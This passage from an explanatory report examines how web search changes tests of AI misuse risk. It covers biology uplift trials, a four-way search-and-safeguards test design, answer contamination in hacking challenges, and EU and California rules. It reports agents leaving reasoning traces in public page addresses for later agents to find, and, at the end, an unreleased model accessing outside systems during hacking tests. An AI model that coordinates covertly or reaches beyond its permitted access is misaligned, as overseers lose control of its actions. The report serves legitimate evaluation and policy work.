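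Researchers at SecureBio and RAND have since argued that lack of practical skill explains less of the result than it first seemed to. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) argue that the critical task began with a choice of materials and method, which participants could make at a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people with AI as having requested the right materials, but many had requested several options and later used the wrong ones. According to the participants' notebooks, only 29 used both the right materials and the right method in their last attempt.

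Twelve people completed that task, which is 21% of the original 56 but 41% of the 29 who made the right choices, so the practical work may have been less of an obstacle than the first figure suggests. The 29 may also have been more capable than the rest, in which case 41% is too high an estimate for novices in general. In the recorded conversations, the models often gave wrong advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes and handle badly worded questions better, so a new trial might find more uplift.

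Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) go further in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, arguing that inexperience is a poor defence because the simplest forms of biological misuse would need only basic laboratory skills. The trial provides some evidence against this, since about 94% of participants failed the core tasks despite having a fully equipped laboratory and 156 hours. A person with more time or some training could do better.

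The evaluation organisation METR (2026) warns, in a post by one of the trial's co-authors, that such trials may underestimate real-world capability because many participants are slow to learn how to use AI well. For example, 40% of those with AI never uploaded a picture, though doing so might have helped them find out what had gone wrong. However, participants who used the models more or uploaded more pictures were not clearly more successful at growing cells, so heavier use alone might not have helped.

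These trials differ too much to combine into one estimate. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity (2026)* advises against directly comparing uplift figures from written tests, computer-based work and laboratories. It also notes that the benefit depends on the user, since a person working alone mainly gains information and help with troubleshooting, while an organised group has the skills and equipment to act on what it learns.

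### What the trials reveal about search

The table shows how the trials differed on the points that matter most for separating the effect of search.

| Trial | Participants | Could the AI search? | Safeguards | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 100 | No | Off for experts, on for students | Written answers |
| Mouton and colleagues | 15 teams | Unclear | On | Written plans |
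| Anthropic | About 8–10 per trial | Unclear | Unclear | Written plans |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 | Yes, with a deep research agent | On | Written answers and code |
| Gupta and colleagues | 527 | Unclear | Version from before added safeguards | Written plans |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 | Unclear | No safety classifiers | Physical results |

The effect of search can't be isolated by comparing OpenAI's result with that of Zhang and colleagues. OpenAI's trial used a closed-book assistant and the trial by Zhang and colleagues included a research agent, but the second trial also used models that were newer by about a year or more, and its participants, tasks and scoring were different.

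Participants in OpenAI's trial visited fewer web pages when they had GPT-4, and people with AI in the laboratory trial ran fewer searches than the internet group. Assistants therefore replace some of the searching people would otherwise do, even when the assistants cannot search the web. This evidence is indirect because it doesn't show whether the replacement makes people more successful.

The only set of tasks on which Zhang and colleagues found no gain from AI was a virology design challenge in which they gave every participant the key scientific paper. Novices scored 58.2% without AI and 53.4% with it. The researchers suggest that the AI had less to contribute because participants no longer had to search the literature. If so, finding the right source may account for much of an assistant's advantage on tasks of this kind.

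Other explanations are possible. The researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions for this challenge, and some models refused to help. The models also did not receive the paper automatically and had to find suitable literature themselves. Even if the original explanation is right, the result concerns finding sources in general, and a closed-book model that remembered the right paper could have provided the same advantage.

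Other results from the same trial suggest that finding information was not the main benefit. When asked which kind of help was most useful, 35% of participants chose explanations of concepts and 25% chose finding information. Judging by their written answers, participants with AI were much more likely to correct a major error, but no more likely to do independent research. Another AI model classified the answers, so this is only a rough guide to how people worked. This finding fits the second position in the dispute over public information, that the benefit comes from checking and judging, but it doesn't point to any particular role for web search.

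Search would not have solved every problem in the laboratory trial. Many participants failed at a choice that depended on the specific materials they had, and probably no web page contained the answer. Better reasoning by the model would have helped more with that choice than better retrieval.

Cost may partly explain the lack of a direct test. With the common settings of a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, a trial would need about 180 people per group to detect the 13-point total uplift in the invented example, and about 3,800 per group to detect the 3 points from search. The laboratory trial had about 76 per group and cost $1.9 million, according to METR.

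The internet-only comparison is also becoming less realistic. Zhang and colleagues and Active Site both had to remove AI summaries from search pages to create it, but someone using Google at home will often see one. Many people would turn to a different assistant if one refused. The *Beam Model Technical Report (2026)*, published in November, compares an early version of the Beam model with another model, Kimi K3, rather than with a search engine. Ten novices used each model to write a plan, and 17 of the 20 scored zero. One person accounted for about 85% of the Kimi group's total score. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant. Even a clear difference would have shown which assistant helps more, but not how much either adds to ordinary search.

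## How should tests of misuse risk account for web search?

Evaluators should test a model on the same requests in four conditions, with search on or off and safeguards on or off, and compare the results with what people can do using only the internet. Testing a model only without search can make a product look safer or more dangerous than it is. When search is on, however, the model may find the test's answers online. Under the EU's code of practice, developers of the most advanced models should test them with the tools that users will have, while California's law mainly covers what developers must publish.

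### What a closed-book test misses

Testing a model without web search underestimates the risk if the product answers questions that the model alone would refuse. In SciHazard, o3 answered about 18% of the hazardous questions and its research version answered 55%, so a developer who tested only o3 would have missed most of the research version's hazardous answers.

A test of the bare model overestimates the risk if some safeguards exist only in the product. ChatGPT agent, for example, has a list of blocked websites and uses monitors to scan its tool calls, and such a test includes neither. SecureBio's results for GPT-6.2 Astra show how much these kinds of safeguards can matter.

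Testing the finished product avoids both errors but doesn't explain the result. A product may give few dangerous answers because the model lacks the knowledge or because the safeguards work. The second case is less reassuring, because someone may find a way past the safeguards.

### The four-way test

The table gives invented results for one model. Each figure is the share of hazardous requests that get a usable dangerous answer.

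| | Safeguards off | Safeguards on |
|---|---|---|
| Search off | 40% | 4% |
| Search on | 50% | 15% |

With safeguards off, the results measure ability, and search raises it by 10 points. With safeguards on, they measure what a customer can get, which rises by 11 points. The two increases are almost the same size, but they have different causes. Without search, the safeguards stop 36 of every 40 dangerous answers, or 90%. With search, they stop only 35 of every 50, or 70%. The share of requests that get a dangerous answer is the model's ability multiplied by the share of dangerous answers that get past the safeguards:

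Search off: 0.40 × 0.10 = 0.04

Search on: 0.50 × 0.30 = 0.15

If the safeguards had still stopped 90% of dangerous answers with search on, customers would have received dangerous answers to 5% of requests. So greater ability accounts for 1 of the 11 percentage points, and weaker safeguards account for the other 10. Counting the two changes in the opposite order attributes 3 points to ability and 8 to safeguards. Either way, this developer should mainly repair the safeguards.

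A different response would be needed if search doubled the model's ability from 40% to 80% while the safeguards still stopped 90% of dangerous answers. The rate at which customers received dangerous answers would rise by only 4 points, from 4% to 8%, but a failure of the safeguards would release twice as many dangerous answers as it would without search.

Turning safeguards off is harder than turning search off, because part of the protection comes from the model's training. Developers therefore test a separate version without the final safety training, which may also differ in other ways. When OpenAI tested the hacking ability of such a version of deep research, it adjusted the settings and tools by hand to improve the results without browsing, but not for the runs with browsing, so the difference between the results may understate how much browsing helped.

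OpenAI had versions of deep research for all four conditions, but it used them mainly to measure knowledge and skill. A full four-way test would also give every version the same harmful requests. Yu and colleagues tested three of the conditions: ordinary models with search, ordinary models without search, and closed-book models without safeguards. They did not test a search agent without safeguards, which would have shown how much search added to ability.

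### Adding people who have only the internet

The four-way test shows what a system will provide, but measuring misuse uplift also requires a comparison with people who have only the internet.

OpenAI included this comparison when it tested ChatGPT agent. People with scientific or technical backgrounds outside biology took two one-hour quizzes about creating biological threats, one with search engines but no language model and one with the agent. On questions about one threat, the average score was 50.5% with the agent and 44.7% without it. On questions about another threat, it was 36.9% with the agent and 37.8% without it.

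OpenAI had designed the experiment to detect only a large effect, so a smaller one could have gone unnoticed. The people with search engines also earned more than a third of the available points, which a test of the agent alone would not have shown. But the participants used an early version of the product, so the result could reflect the agent's lack of ability, its safeguards, or both. A third group using the version without safety training would have helped to separate these explanations.

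### When the model finds the test's answers

Contamination occurs when a system scores higher on a test because it found the answers online. Developers already try to keep test questions out of their training data, but OpenAI explains that once a model can browse, the answers must also be absent from the public internet.

OpenAI measured the problem with "capture the flag" challenges, in which a player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text. It gave deep research more than 100 public challenges, many of which had solutions online.

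| Difficulty | Solved within 12 attempts, no browsing | Solved within 12 attempts, browsing | Success per attempt, browsing | Success per attempt, browsing, contaminated attempts removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High school | 82% | 92% | 62.9% | 59.1% |
| University | 55% | 91% | 56.8% | 39% |
| Professional | 47% | 70% | 29.6% | 17.7% |

OpenAI concluded that contamination accounted for most of the 36 points that browsing appeared to add on the university-level challenges. In many attempts, the agent had found crucial steps or the hidden text itself in published solutions. After OpenAI removed those attempts, success rates with and without browsing were within the margin of error of each other.

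Removing attempts in which an agent looked for a published solution can make the corrected score too high, because the agent may look mainly when it is stuck and would probably have failed. Runs without browsing don't have this problem, so it is reassuring that they gave similar results.

OpenAI was more cautious in the second system card, for ChatGPT agent. For hacking, it focused on results without browsing. A version of o3 that could browse and had no refusal training had originally scored 43% on correcting errors in laboratory procedures, but OpenAI reported a lower score after removing more contamination. Published answers don't always inflate scores, though. On a test of reproducing AI research papers, browsing gave no advantage even though code from the papers was online.

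Contamination affects other companies' agents too. In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) tested search agents on three widely used question sets. For about 3% of questions, the agents found the dataset with its answers on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. When the researchers blocked the site, accuracy on those questions fell. A later study, *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026), found contamination in every test it examined. In one older medical test, the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions were available online.

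Repeated testing can make this worse. Some commercial websites automatically create a permanent public page for each search query. According to *Emergent stigmergic coordination in AI agents?*, which discusses an Anthropic finding, agents that repeat a test can leave traces of their reasoning in the addresses of such pages, where later agents may find them.

Search may also contribute little to a good score on a test that allows it. The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know* describes a 2026 study in which leading models mostly used the web to confirm answers they already had. Their performance fell sharply when they didn't already have the answers. Running the same questions with search off would show how much search contributed.

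### When finding the answer is the ability that matters

Removing contaminated attempts makes sense if the test should measure reasoning. But a person who wants to cause harm doesn't care whether the agent worked out the answer or found it. If the agent can find a working procedure online, a score that leaves out contaminated attempts understates what the agent can provide.

This objection applies only to some tests. A published solution to a hacking puzzle exists because somebody set the puzzle. No equivalent page exists for a particular bank's server, so an agent that copies the solution has shown little about its ability to attack the bank. But a public notice about a flaw in the bank's software would exist without any test, and a real attacker could use it. A reasonable rule is therefore to block answer keys, solutions and discussions of the test, and leave everything else available.

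The reasoning view suits tests of whether a model can do something new, such as finding an unknown software flaw or designing a new biological threat. These tests must use unpublished questions or run with search turned off. The retrieval view suits tests of whether a system will supply known hazardous information, exploit a published flaw or combine information scattered across papers. Turning search off in those tests would remove the ability they are meant to measure.

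Unpublished questions can serve both purposes. With OpenAI's virology questions, for example, browsing helped deep research even though no answers had been published.

When it is unclear whether a page counts as contamination, evaluators can report the score with and without the affected attempts. OpenAI did this for hacking and found that deep research stayed below its "High" risk threshold whether or not those attempts were counted.

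Retrieval alone doesn't establish uplift, which also depends on whether people with a search engine could find and use the same page.

### Live pages, saved pages and repeated runs

Saved pages, such as those Nawal and colleagues used, make tests easier to repeat but leave out the agent's own searching. If the agent is allowed to search, it may request a page that nobody saved.

Testing with live search is closer to real use than testing with saved pages, but pages and rankings change, so two models tested a week apart may see different material. No published study appears to have compared the same harmful requests on live and saved pages, so it is unknown how much the choice matters. One compromise is to run the test live, save every query and page, and rerun the final stage from the saved copies when comparing safeguards. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* also recommends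 keeping these records so that auditors can look for contamination. They would also show whether a model with search turned on had searched.

Changes to the web can make a test's answer key wrong. In a test about well-known people, OpenAI found that deep research sometimes lost points for accurate answers because the key was out of date. For example, it might correctly list more of a person's children than the key did.

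The product can also change during testing. OpenAI reports that while SecureBio was testing ChatGPT agent, the agent apparently stopped running long series of searches and began answering after about 15 seconds of reasoning. Its scores on two sets of questions fell below o3's. Evaluators who had not noticed the change could have concluded that search made the model worse.

Even a stable product gives different answers to the same request. Suppose an agent gives a dangerous answer in 5% of runs. A single run will usually miss it, but the chance of getting at least one dangerous answer in 12 tries is

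1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 46%

A test should report both the average result and the result of repeated attempts, because a determined person can try again. OpenAI warns that its confidence intervals account for variation between attempts but not for the choice of questions, so they can be too narrow for small tests.

Grading is likely to cost more than running the agents. A four-way test with 200 requests and five runs in each condition would produce 4,000 answers, half of them with search. Google puts the cost of a typical research task at one to three dollars, so the answers with search would cost $2,000 to $6,000. If experts spent an hour and a half on each answer, as they did for SciHazard, grading would take 6,000 hours. OpenAI acknowledges that the longer and more nuanced answers from deep research are harder to grade at scale. In practice, an AI judge would have to grade most of the answers against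 a checklist, with experts checking a sample.

### What the EU code requires

Companies can voluntarily follow the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to comply with parts of the AI Act. The European Commission says the code's safety chapter is relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models. The full text is available as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

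Appendix 3.2 of the chapter requires tests to match how people are expected to use the model, including "equivalent scaffolding and/or tool access". The requirement covers products the developer is planning or considering as well as those already on sale. A company that intends to put a model in a research agent should therefore test it with search before release. The tests must also match the methods that people trying to misuse the model could use.

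Other provisions cover much of the four-way test. Appendix 3.3 requires developers to test whether safeguards work, including against attempts to get past them. Their reports to the EU's AI Office must compare the risk when safeguards are in place with the risk when the model's abilities are fully drawn out. The chapter doesn't specifically require a test with search off, and it lists human uplift studies only as one possible method. A developer could therefore comply without finding out how much of the risk comes from search.

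Adding search to a released model can trigger a new assessment, but doesn't always. Under Measure 7.6, a developer must update its report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something, such as "access to additional tools", has materially undermined its case that the risk is acceptable. If the trigger is a deliberate change to the model, the developer must finish the update and a full risk assessment before releasing the change. It doesn't have to repeat parts of an earlier assessment that still apply, so it would have less to do if it had already tested the model with search.

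The chapter focuses on large-scale risks, mainly weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and mass manipulation. Companies must also consider other possible risks, such as those to public mental health, but the chapter would not normally cover a single dangerous answer to a person in crisis.

Search can also affect which models the rules cover. The European Commission can treat a model's use of tools as decisive when determining whether the model poses systemic risk, although the Commission describes its thinking about AI agents as preliminary.

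### California's law and OpenAI's framework

California's SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report before it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one, according to a California Legislature analysis. That phrase could be read to include or exclude adding search to an otherwise unchanged model. A developer could argue that the model is the same, while a regulator could reply that its abilities have changed.

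California's SB 53 defines a "catastrophic risk" as one involving death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). The law excludes risks from information that is already publicly accessible in a "substantially similar" form (text reproduced in Emerging Technology Observatory, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). According to a California Assembly analysis, the public source must be something other than a foundation model, meaning a large general-purpose AI model, so an AI-written summary on a search page would probably not count.

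The exclusion clearly covers an assistant that copies a dangerous paragraph from a website, but it may not cover a research report that combines facts from 40 websites into a plan that none of them contains. Comparing the report with what people produce using only a search engine would help show whether it does.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), published in May, explains how the company's practices fit California's law and the EU code. OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework remains the basis for managing the most serious risks, and the new framework notes that the two may define catastrophic risk differently. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, the new framework requires updates if a model's abilities change materially or if new integrations raise the risk. Adding search could meet either condition, depending on what the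 company's own tests show. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI announced in August that it was preparing another version of the Preparedness Framework after an unreleased model accessed outside systems during internal hacking tests.
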